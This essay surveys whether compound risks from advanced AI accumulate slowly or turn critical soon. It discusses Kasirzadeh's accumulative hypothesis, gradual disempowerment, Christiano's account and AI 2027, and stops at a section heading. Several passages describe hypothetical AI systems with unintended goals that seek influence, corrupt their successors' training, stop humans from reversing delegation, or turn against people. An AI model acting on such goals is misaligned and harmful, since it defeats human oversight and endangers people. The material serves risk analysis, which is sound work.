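# Whether Compound Risks from Advanced AI Build Up Slowly or Turn Critical Soon

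## What compound risk means, and why its shape and its date are separate questions

A compound risk arises when two or more hazards or weaknesses occur together or affect one another, such as a flood during a power cut. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) use the idea because many of the harms they expect, including cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI systems, concentrated power, job loss and false information, could make one another worse. Some researchers expect the damage to build up over decades, some think a catastrophic combination is possible within a few years, and others expect society to adapt before either happens.

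Almost none of the component harms is new. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to civilizational collapse, points out that societies already face cyberattacks, false information, economic crises, military mistakes and breakdowns of infrastructure that have nothing to do with advanced AI. It is less clear how much more likely, larger or faster AI makes such events, how tightly it ties them together, and whether people can still control them.

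### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The basic terms for describing risk come from research on disasters and climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Its *Glossary* defines a hazard as a potential event or trend that may cause death, injury or damage. Exposure is the presence of people, services or assets where the hazard could harm them, and vulnerability is their propensity to suffer harm. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) counts human activities among hazards, so these terms can be applied to AI with little difficulty.

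Suppose that criminals use an AI model to write code that breaks into hospital computers. The attack is the hazard, and the exposure is the set of hospitals that run the targeted software. Vulnerability determines how badly the attack disrupts each hospital, so one with paper backups and a practised drill loses a day, while one without them loses a month. The *Hazard* page on PreventionWeb, the disaster office's information site, gives the relation as risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Vulnerability has no good units, so the formula can't give exact results, but it does show that AI can raise a risk without creating a new hazard. A government that moves its benefits office onto one AI system increases exposure, and if it then dismisses the clerks who knew the old procedure, it also increases vulnerability.

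*A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) adds people's responses as a fourth ingredient, because a response to one risk can increase another. During the Cape Town drought of 2015–2018, wealthier residents invested in private water supplies, which put the city's revenue at risk when it needed money for the drought. Similarly, a state that expands surveillance to catch AI-assisted fraud could concentrate power.

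A society's resilience is the size of shock it can absorb and still recover from. (The IPCC and UNDRR use the word more broadly, to include the capacity to adapt and reorganise.) A threshold is the level of stress beyond which a system no longer returns to its former state. Simpson and colleagues describe Caribbean fishing communities whose resilience falls even without a storm. As catches decline, fishers turn to methods that damage the coral reefs, which take most of the energy out of incoming waves, and they spend the savings that would have paid for rebuilding. A village may then fail to recover from the next hurricane, even if it is no stronger than the last one.

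### Coincidence, cascade and common cause

Climate researchers have not agreed on names for the ways risks combine. Simpson and colleagues found that the IPCC's glossaries define only two such terms, while its recent special reports use at least a dozen others. The distinctions themselves vary less than their names, and three of them matter for AI.

The simplest form of compound risk is coincidence, where two independent problems occur at the same time. Simpson and colleagues call this aggregation, and their example is a wildfire and an earthquake. For AI, an example would be an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a region's hospitals in the same week that an unrelated fault in a trading algorithm freezes a large bank. Both would need the same emergency staff and the same hours of a minister's attention, so the joint damage can exceed the sum of what each would cause alone.

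A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes the next. For example, drought kills trees, the dead trees feed a wildfire, and the burnt slope gives way in a landslide. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an AI chain in which a race to build AI raises geopolitical tension, and an authoritarian regime then carries out an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. In some chains, the last failure worsens the first. According to the IPCC, cascading impacts depend more on the size of the vulnerability than on that of the hazard. If that is also true of AI, the strength of the initial attack is a poor predictor of how far the chain will continue.

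In a common-cause failure, one condition, such as a shared supplier or a competitive race, raises several risks at once. It is easy to mistake for a cascade because several things fail in quick succession. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024), a study of how crises in different global systems become entangled, lists "common stresses" as a separate pathway from "domino effects". The distinction matters because a common cause can disable a system and its backup together. Simpson and colleagues report that in the European heatwave of 2018, railway lines buckled while low rivers restricted shipping, the alternative to rail. The same hot, dry summer caused both problems independently. The equivalent in AI would be banks, hospitals and ministries that all rely on one company's model and inherit the same flaw at the same time. A race between developers works in a similar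 way if it leads all of them to cut testing, since that raises the risks of accidents, misuse and loss of control together.

The mechanism changes the odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two services fails in 10% of years.

- If the failures are independent, both fail in the same year 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10).
- If a failure of the first brings down the second half the time, both fail in 5% of years (0.10 × 0.50).
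- If a shared supplier fails in 5% of years and takes both services with it, while each service's remaining failures are independent, the figure is a little over 5%.

The last two cases therefore look nearly identical in the record but need different repairs. Cutting the link between the services stops the cascade, but the remedy for a supplier failure is a second supplier. The average number of failures per year is the same in all three cases, and the dependence changes how often they occur together. This holds only while the size of each loss stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that causal interactions may change the component losses themselves, so an analyst cannot work out each loss in isolation and add them up.

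Interactions between risks do not always make things worse. In 2018, drought in northern and central Europe coincided with higher rainfall in the south, where good harvests held down food prices. A forecast of compound risk will be too high if it counts only the interactions that reinforce risks, but treating every risk separately will often produce an underestimate. Which error is larger for AI is an empirical question.

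### Gradual or abrupt, soon or late

*A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler et al., 2020) includes a "preconditioned" type of event, in which an existing condition makes a later hazard worse. The standard example is rain on already saturated soil. The soil may take weeks to fill and the flood a single night, so it is unclear whether to call the disaster slow or sudden. People arguing about AI face the same difficulty, and they often also confuse "gradual" with "far off" and "abrupt" with "soon".

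These are two questions. The shape of a harm is the way it is spread over time: a harm is abrupt if one event, or a short run of events, does most of the damage, and gradual if the damage comes in many steps of which none is decisive. The date is when the harm is complete, or at least past repair. All four combinations are possible, and each of these examples is invented:

- **Abrupt and soon.** Two years from now a very capable AI system escapes its developers' control and disables the power grids of several countries within a week.
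- **Abrupt and late.** The same thing happens in 2060, after decades in which AI caused no great trouble.
- **Gradual and late.** Over forty years people lose the means of telling true records from forged ones. Courts, elections and markets work a little worse each decade, until a mild recession finishes them off.
- **Gradual and soon.** Firms and ministries hand one task after another to AI: first drafting, then hiring and lending, then procurement. Each handover is reversible when it happens. Four years on, the people who could have taken the work back have left and the training courses have closed, and nobody can point to the day on which control was lost.

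The last combination is the easiest to overlook. It is possible because "gradual" has no fixed length. The IPCC defines abrupt change as change substantially faster than is typical in a system's own history, so it counts a large climate shift that takes a few decades as abrupt. For a change in how people work, a few decades would be an ordinary pace. By the same test, a four-year handover of government to machines might qualify as abrupt, which is a reason to define shape by the number of steps rather than by speed.

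*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" path to catastrophe, through one abrupt event, with an "accumulative" path, through many smaller disruptions. Kasirzadeh plots both paths against time but notes that the axis is purely illustrative and has no specific units, so the plot doesn't date either path. Her accumulative path also mixes the two shapes, with a slow weakening followed by a quick collapse. Lawrence and colleagues similarly describe global crises as slow-moving stresses that meet a fast-moving trigger. Two observers of such a process could disagree about its shape merely because one is watching the stress and the other is waiting for the trigger.

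### Adding up risk over the years

The date question has a simple piece of mathematics behind it. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. (The term comes from the statistics of survival, and "hazard" there has only a loose connection with the attacks and floods above.) If the rate is h for a whole year, the chance of getting through that year without the event is exp(−h). The chance of getting through several years is the product of the yearly chances, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. The probability P that the event happens at some point in n years is whatever remains:

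P = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

At an invented rate of 2% a year, the rates sum to 0.10 over 5 years, and P is 9.5%. Over 25 years they sum to 0.50, but P is 39% rather than 50%, because the sum includes years after the catastrophe has already happened.

The danger could instead be concentrated in a short period, with no hazard for three years, 10% a year for the next five, and none afterwards. The sum over 25 years is again 0.50, so P is again 39%. But P for the first five years is quite different, at 18%, because they include two of the dangerous years. If the rate climbs evenly from zero to 4% a year across the 25 years, the total is also 0.50.

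| Hazard rate (all invented) | First 3 years | First 5 years | First 8 years | All 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% a year | 5.8% | 9.5% | 15% | 39% |
| Zero for 3 years, 10% a year for 5, then zero | 0% | 18% | 39% | 39% |
| Rising evenly from zero to 4% a year | 0.7% | 2% | 5% | 39% |

Three people with these beliefs would give the same answer about the next 25 years, but their answers about the next five would differ by a factor of nine. After eight years without a catastrophe, the person who expected a short dangerous period would think the danger was over, while the person who believed in a steady 2% annual risk would still see a 29% chance of catastrophe in the remaining 17 years.

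The formula does not depend on shape. The middle row fits both a sudden loss of control in year six and a gradual handover that becomes irreversible in year six. But the formula needs an event with a date, so for gradual harm someone has to choose a marker, such as the first year in which a government could no longer reverse the handover. A looser marker gives a higher P.

### AGI and AGI timelines

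Much of the argument about dates concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Each forecast defines it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and test for this with the tests psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, describes a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes both definitions and rejects them, arguing that human cognition is not truly general.

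The choice of definition can settle whether AGI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, finds that GPT-4 and GPT-5, the models Hendrycks and colleagues scored in the 2025 study, fail the well-educated-adult standard. That standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and the models had severe gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. The finding does not cover later models. A forecaster with a more lenient standard could have declared AGI on the same evidence, so two forecasters who give different dates may not disagree about the technology at all.

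An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. A single year, usually the median, leaves out much of that distribution. Two people may both give a median of 2040 (the figures are again invented) while one puts 5% on arrival by 2030 and the other 25%. For anyone preparing for the next few years, the probability of arrival by 2030 matters more than the median. Forecasting catastrophe from a timeline also requires a view of how dangerous AGI would be once it existed, and of the harm AI could do without it. Kasirzadeh notes that some writers think systems with extreme but narrow abilities could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

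The three main positions in the debate focus on different questions. The accumulative view focuses on the shape of the risk. It is Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that many smaller AI harms can weaken society until a modest shock brings irreversible collapse. The near-term view focuses on the date. It is that a critical combination, a set of conditions that together make catastrophe likely although none would alone, could arise within a few years. The adaptation view focuses on whether the harm outruns society's capacity to recover. It is that AI's risks will build slowly enough for institutions, firms and individuals to absorb them as they appear.

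## The case for slow accumulation

The accumulative view began as an objection to how many writers define an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh, whose paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord reserves "catastrophe" for a "single decisive event". By that definition, a series of smaller harms can't count, however badly it ends. She finds that researchers also separate existential risks from social harms. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, has said that, unlike his own concerns, those of Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics, are not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that ordinary social harms can themselves be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

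### How small harms could add up

Her argument uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. She traces a collapse through four stages. First, a disturbance occurs, such as a software bug in one AI model. It then spreads to whatever depends on that model. Next, the effect grows because other systems build on the flawed output or because it feeds back to where it began. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes suddenly.

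A decisive catastrophe can also follow this path, but it has a single source. In the usual example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence (an AI far more able than people) has the job of making as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, then factories and power stations, because every extra resource lets it make more paperclips. Each acquisition also makes it harder to stop.

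In the accumulative version, risk comes from many sources, none especially powerful. Trading algorithms unsettle markets, recommendation systems spread falsehoods, and automated hiring changes who gets work. Each disturbance stays mostly within its own part of society until it meets the others where those parts connect. In Kasirzadeh's political example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions with every round.

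She accepts that societies can recover, and the dips in her zigzag graph of the accumulative path stand for local recoveries. But most of her argument depends on the claim that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as the damage mounts, so that each recovery is less complete than the last.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with "the perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The details and figures below are part of this thought experiment, not forecasts.

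In one scenario, AI assistants manage homes, offices and cities by 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made public information so unreliable that rational debate is nearly impossible. The assistants can manipulate people more effectively than advertisements because they persist and adapt to each person's responses, and each successful manipulation makes the next one easier.

Insecurity takes several forms. Criminals break into internet-connected fridges and mirrors, steal identities, and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer check what is true, even in private life, because a forged message looks the same as a real one from a friend.

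Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching. Kasirzadeh counts this loss of free expression as an infringement of rights, along with the loss of privacy when AI systems gather huge amounts of personal data. Discriminatory profiling and unwarranted scrutiny make both losses worse.

In a slow-accumulation scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments tried to introduce a universal basic income, but companies resisted the taxes that would have paid for it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, each with its own technology and financial system.

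Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already destabilised, and the crash causes riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy at home to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each earlier harm has removed something that would have helped with recovery.

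Under the hypothesis, a modest shock should be enough to cause collapse, but the story uses a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the accumulated weakness. The engineered pathogens also play no part in the final sequence. A better test would apply the same small shock to a healthy society and a weakened one and compare the results. Kasirzadeh asks for computer simulations of this kind, but her paper contains none.

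### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that needs no shock, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation in them. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or even disobeying.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people control them deliberately, through votes, purchases and strikes. The rest is that these systems have always needed people to function, and so have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

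American consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century. Businesses serve customers who have money, and most customers earn that money by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex ones, but AI could take over those as well.

Competition would then push firms to hand over more decisions, since a company that insists on close human oversight would be slower than its rivals. The expectation of automation also makes automation more necessary, because students and employers stop paying for skills that they think a machine will soon have, which leaves fewer capable people. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early period and collapse before automation is complete, so someone watching only wages might see no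 problem until quite late.

Their account of culture treats ideas and customs as things that spread from person to person and compete. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ones also spread, but the damage has been limited because a community ruined by an idea can no longer pass it on. If AI systems come to write, distribute and select most cultural material, an idea could spread widely even as its human followers suffer.

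Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The example is only weak evidence for the larger claim, because people did most of the spreading, but it shows a cultural pattern surviving partly because machines reproduce it easily.

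The state needs citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator depends on police willing to follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give everyone else less attention. If AI companies supplied most tax revenue and machines did most policing, governments would have even less reason to listen to citizens. Rentier states are the best historical evidence in the paper, but they still employ human soldiers and clerks, so they show only the effect of a partial loss of dependence.

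Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy or culture would move the problem to the state. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, for example, citizens who used to fund the government would live on its payments. The government would then have power over them at a time when it needed them less. Asking it to regulate AI-made culture would similarly give it more control over what citizens know. Companies that profit from automation could also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

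The process could stop at what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, where people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar route, from widespread use of AI to the loss of paid work and then to people who cannot afford to survive. Whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe depends on how much one values self-government. Kulveit and colleagues regard losing it as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody gets poorer.

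### Christiano's earlier account

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, anticipated much of this in his widely read essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought that a sudden takeover by a malicious machine was probably the wrong picture of failure. In the first half of his account, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure, which "could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe". In the discussion below the essay, he imagines people training AI to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video. Things go wrong while the videos still look fine, and only someone who understood very complicated facts could see the problem.

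In the second half, training also produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Christiano's central examples of influence included control of the military. He partly anticipated both later accounts, because his essay describes an unnoticed drift, as in gradual disempowerment, and an abrupt ending, as in the accumulative view.

He was also franker than most about speed. When the researcher Carl Shulman pressed him, Christiano said that the slow phase was where people still had a chance to act, but that to an onlooker it "could be pretty brief". He thought the AI takeover might follow within something like a year. (He also said that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.)

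### Where the two accounts differ

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and gradual disempowerment are close enough that critics often treat them together, but they describe different endings.

| | Accumulative view | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A modest shock to a weakened society | None needed |
| Visibility | People see the separate harms but may miss the loss of resilience | Growth and efficient services can hide the loss of influence |
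| Reversibility | Harder after each harm, impossible after the collapse | Harder as institutions stop needing people, with no clear last moment |
| Speed | Slow weakening, then rapid collapse | As fast as institutions replace people with AI |
| Dates | None, though the story takes place in 2040 | None |

Society stops working in Kasirzadeh's account, while in the other it works very well but for purposes that have less and less to do with people. The warning signs would therefore be nearly opposite, since frequent breakdowns and slow repairs would suggest the first danger, while the second could come with fewer breakdowns than ever. Remedies can also conflict. For example, an automated backup for a hospital's records office makes the hospital more resilient, but it also makes the hospital less dependent on the people who work there.

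Neither account requires the build-up to take decades. The perfect storm's date is only illustrative, but the unmanaged spread of AI begins in the late 2020s and the weakening takes little more than ten years. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with an overnight takeover and may not last many years. Kulveit and colleagues give no date of their own, but they quote a 2024 estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040.

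Critch offers no calculation in the quoted passage, so his numbers are a personal judgement. They are an example of a forecast in which risk builds gradually but becomes critical soon. The date depends on how quickly firms and governments adopt AI, which neither paper estimates.

### Whether societies recover between harms

Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people repair them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does 4 points of new damage to a society each year, and the society repairs 20% of its outstanding damage each year. The damage levels off at 20 points, where yearly repair equals yearly harm. If collapse becomes possible only at 50 points, the damage stays well below that level.

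A second society suffers the same harm but repairs only 5% a year. Its damage heads towards 80 points and passes 50 in the twentieth year. If the yearly harm doubles to 8 points, the second society's damage passes 50 in the eighth year, while the first society's levels off at 40, still short of collapse. Even a long list of AI harms therefore can't establish the accumulative view without evidence about repair. Kasirzadeh explains why repair might slow down, chiefly because distrust and political division make cooperation harder, but she does not measure it.

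In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, mainly objects that both accounts leave out repair and contain only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that they describe a society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". His counterexamples include the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, with its strong employment protection and social security, may absorb job losses that would cause serious unrest elsewhere.

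He is right that neither paper covers organised resistance in much detail, but "only" is too strong. Kasirzadeh's zigzag allows for local recoveries, and her surveillance example includes resisting citizens. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and argue that an AI-equipped state could suppress them. They also address national differences, arguing that countries that hold back from AI may end up weaker than those that don't.

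The historical examples are not entirely reassuring either. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance can also cause the shock. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people's expectation of very advanced AI causes before the technology arrives. He considers a future in which a long period of gradual disempowerment ends in a sudden revolution, which closely resembles Kasirzadeh's slow weakening and abrupt collapse. He also warns against survivorship bias, since the historical examples leave out societies that failed to correct themselves and did not survive.

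So the objection lowers the probability of a smooth slide without showing that conflict would end well.

### Why small failures may not prompt a correction

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to question the common assumption that a few bad accidents will frighten governments into acting. She is replying to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what could prevent it. They find four "survival stories". Technical limits might stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or a cultural change might lead to a ban. If AI does become powerful, its goals might be compatible with human survival, or people might be able to control it safely.

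Vredenburgh objects that their model fits decisive risk better than accumulative risk. In the model, a technical limit on AI removes the later dangers. But if the danger comes from AI already embedded in banks, ministries and armies, freezing its abilities leaves the danger in place, because institutions could go on connecting the systems they already have.

An accident that leads to a ban is also less likely. She compares this to banking, where decades of deregulation let banks hold smaller cash reserves. For a long time, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortages caused little alarm and led to no stricter rules. The system seemed robust until reserves fell below a tipping point, after which a shock could bring down many banks at once. The earlier shortages had given no useful warning and had arguably made people more confident.

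The analogy illustrates hidden fragility well but permanence less well, because governments and central banks did repair the banking system after the financial crisis. One of the repairs was the stress test, in which a regulator works out how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh recommends stress tests for AI too. One might measure how well a health service would manage if its main model were unavailable for a month. She acknowledges that researchers still have to develop such tests for social systems.

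Vredenburgh also does not expect careful reflection to lead easily to a ban. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, a government should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. The result depends on whether the government judges decisions one at a time or all together. Suppose 500 separate deployments of AI each have a 0.1% chance, an invented figure, of contributing to catastrophe. A rule that forbids any risk above 1% would permit every deployment if each were judged separately. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one contributes to catastrophe is about 39%, so the same rule would forbid them as a group. Vredenburgh sees no basis in the principle for choosing between the two approaches, and politicians' short-term thinking about climate change makes her pessimistic about which they would choose.

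### Whether the damage would be permanent

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This is a good argument that a collapse could spread worldwide. It also gives some reason to think recovery would be harder, since there might be no unaffected region to send help, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible.

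Her scenario has a further difficulty. Data centres need electricity, so a collapse that begins with the power grids would also disable much of the AI that caused it. The survivors would have lost a great deal, but they would have fewer machines to compete with. The loss would be permanent only if something else happened, such as a vast war or the release of the engineered pathogens.

Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger case for permanence. They point out that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to support basic needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove that reliance on people. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world that has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. In that world, people have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems are powerful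 enough to stop anyone who tries to reverse the change.

This argument requires AI to replace people almost completely. As long as human technicians have to maintain power stations and repair chip factories, they can refuse to work, and their refusal would matter a great deal. An economy could therefore hand over most of its office work to AI within a few years and still be some way from humans permanently losing influence, though reversing the handover may become difficult long before it becomes impossible.

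### What would count against the view

The accumulative hypothesis is hard to refute in its present form. A calm decade would not count against it, though a decade of rising harm would support it, because fragility can grow unnoticed and Kasirzadeh allows for recoveries. She answers the objection that the model is too complex to be useful by arguing that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That may be good policy, but she doesn't specify what monitoring would have to find for the hypothesis to be wrong, and she leaves the critical thresholds for later work.

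One way to test the central claim would be to measure how long hospitals, markets and courts take to recover from AI incidents. If incidents became more common but recovery took no longer, that would be evidence against the claim, and faster recovery would be stronger evidence against it.

Gradual disempowerment offers more to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex legislation has become. They set no thresholds for concern or reassurance. But if AI came to do most intellectual work while labour's share stayed near 60% and elections kept changing policy as much as before, people's influence would seem to depend on their participation much less than Kulveit and colleagues think. Rising wages alone would not be enough to count against their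 view, because their model has wages rising before they fall.

One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong complained that it needed more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, with the passage on rentier states as a partial exception. The complaint is fair, because the paper makes a good case that such a process could happen but contains little that would let anyone assign it a probability. Kasirzadeh's conclusion is similarly limited. She says only that there is no inherent reason to think her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

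*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, estimates that these risks are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The figure is a guess, but it is reasonable to question how much priority these risks deserve, since even people who accept the mechanism may think that something else will happen first.

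### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

Most technical work on AI safety aims at alignment, making AI systems do what people want. If that work succeeded, one might expect people to use their AI assistants to notice the drift and stop it. Shulman made this argument against Christiano in 2019. He thought the halfway state was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as manipulative social media. If they had lost the power to do this, the loss of control would soon be nearly total.

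*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing might be a serious mistake. It also suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that alignment with individual users or developers is not enough, because the drift can occur while every AI system follows its instructions. A company's AI might faithfully help it replace its staff, and a ministry's AI might help it predict and prevent protests. Competition may leave these deployers little freedom to choose differently. Mowshowitz calls this the "Phase 2" problem, which is how people keep their influence even after they have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse in Phase 1.

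In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author tentatively argued that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might not be able to solve important collective problems. The main question is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent together. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might find an agreement that human negotiators had missed. They might also discover cleverer threats and commitments, or advise their governments to reject any deal that could leave them weaker later.

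Shulman's argument is persuasive where one group can fix a problem by itself, as when a company changes its own algorithm. It is less persuasive where any group that acts alone would put itself at a disadvantage, which is true of most of the pressures Kulveit and colleagues describe. For example, a firm that keeps its human managers bears the cost of doing so, even if every firm would prefer that they all keep theirs.

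## The case for a critical combination within a few years

People who hold the near-term view usually worry about four conditions that rapid progress in AI could bring together: AI systems with dangerous capabilities, enough autonomy to use them, competition that pushes companies and states to deploy them early, and oversight too weak to catch problems. Each is more manageable alone. For example, a model able to break into a power grid does little harm if it acts only on instruction and people check its work. Likewise, poor oversight of a model that can only draft letters does not threaten anyone's survival.

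### Why the conditions might arrive together

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, organised its first *Frontier Risk Report* around whether AI agents working inside the companies that built them have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. These agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Ordinary commercial progress could supply much of what they would need. The skill that lets an agent repair software flaws also lets it exploit them, and companies give agents wide access and let them run unattended because that saves the most labour. Motive is less certain because training would have to produce goals that developers did not intend, but a criminal or an ambitious government could supply the motive instead.

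Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, stresses how much faster AI moves than politics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which put AI's growing role in building its successors first among his concerns. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes his request that developers "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A chief executive has reasons to exaggerate what his products can do, though a request for slower progress doesn't fit that motive well.

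Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain how the conditions could share a cause in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI's own contribution to AI research compresses years of progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

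Such an acceleration would bring dangerous capabilities sooner, in some fields faster than defences could follow. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time. In cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital, defence might keep pace. Oversight would also weaken, because people doing less of the research would lose the chance to notice problems and eventually the expertise to fix them. A system with unwanted goals could also corrupt the training of its successors.

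Automated research would also make competition between states more dangerous. A state that expected a rival to turn a modest lead into a decisive one might threaten or attack that rival first, which could raise the risk of war even before any AI had disobeyed anyone.

The dangers could then worsen one another. Qureshi (2026) argues in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that AI systems that already held crucial roles in the economy could more easily gather the resources to disempower people. Malicious users would also be more dangerous if automated science produced new weapons before defenses against them. A government that could manage one such problem per decade might face several in a single term.

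### *AI 2027* as an illustration

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group saw a lack of good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

In the story, AI agents at a fictional American company automate programming and then AI research during 2027. Chinese spies steal one of the company's models, which narrows its lead. Researchers later find evidence that their newest system has goals of its own, and a small committee must decide whether to stop using it with a Chinese rival close behind. Pausing could let the rival catch up, and the company depends on the suspect system for research that few people there still understand well enough to check.

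The story has two endings. In the first, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If it still needed human electricians, killing them would endanger it. In the second, alignment succeeds and power passes by default to a few dozen technology magnates and American officials, so even the better ending includes one of the component harms.

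The year in the title was never the group's settled forecast. Before publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The scenario is best read as a demonstration of how the conditions could interact, and it gives little evidence about how likely they are to do so.

### How quickly the odds can change

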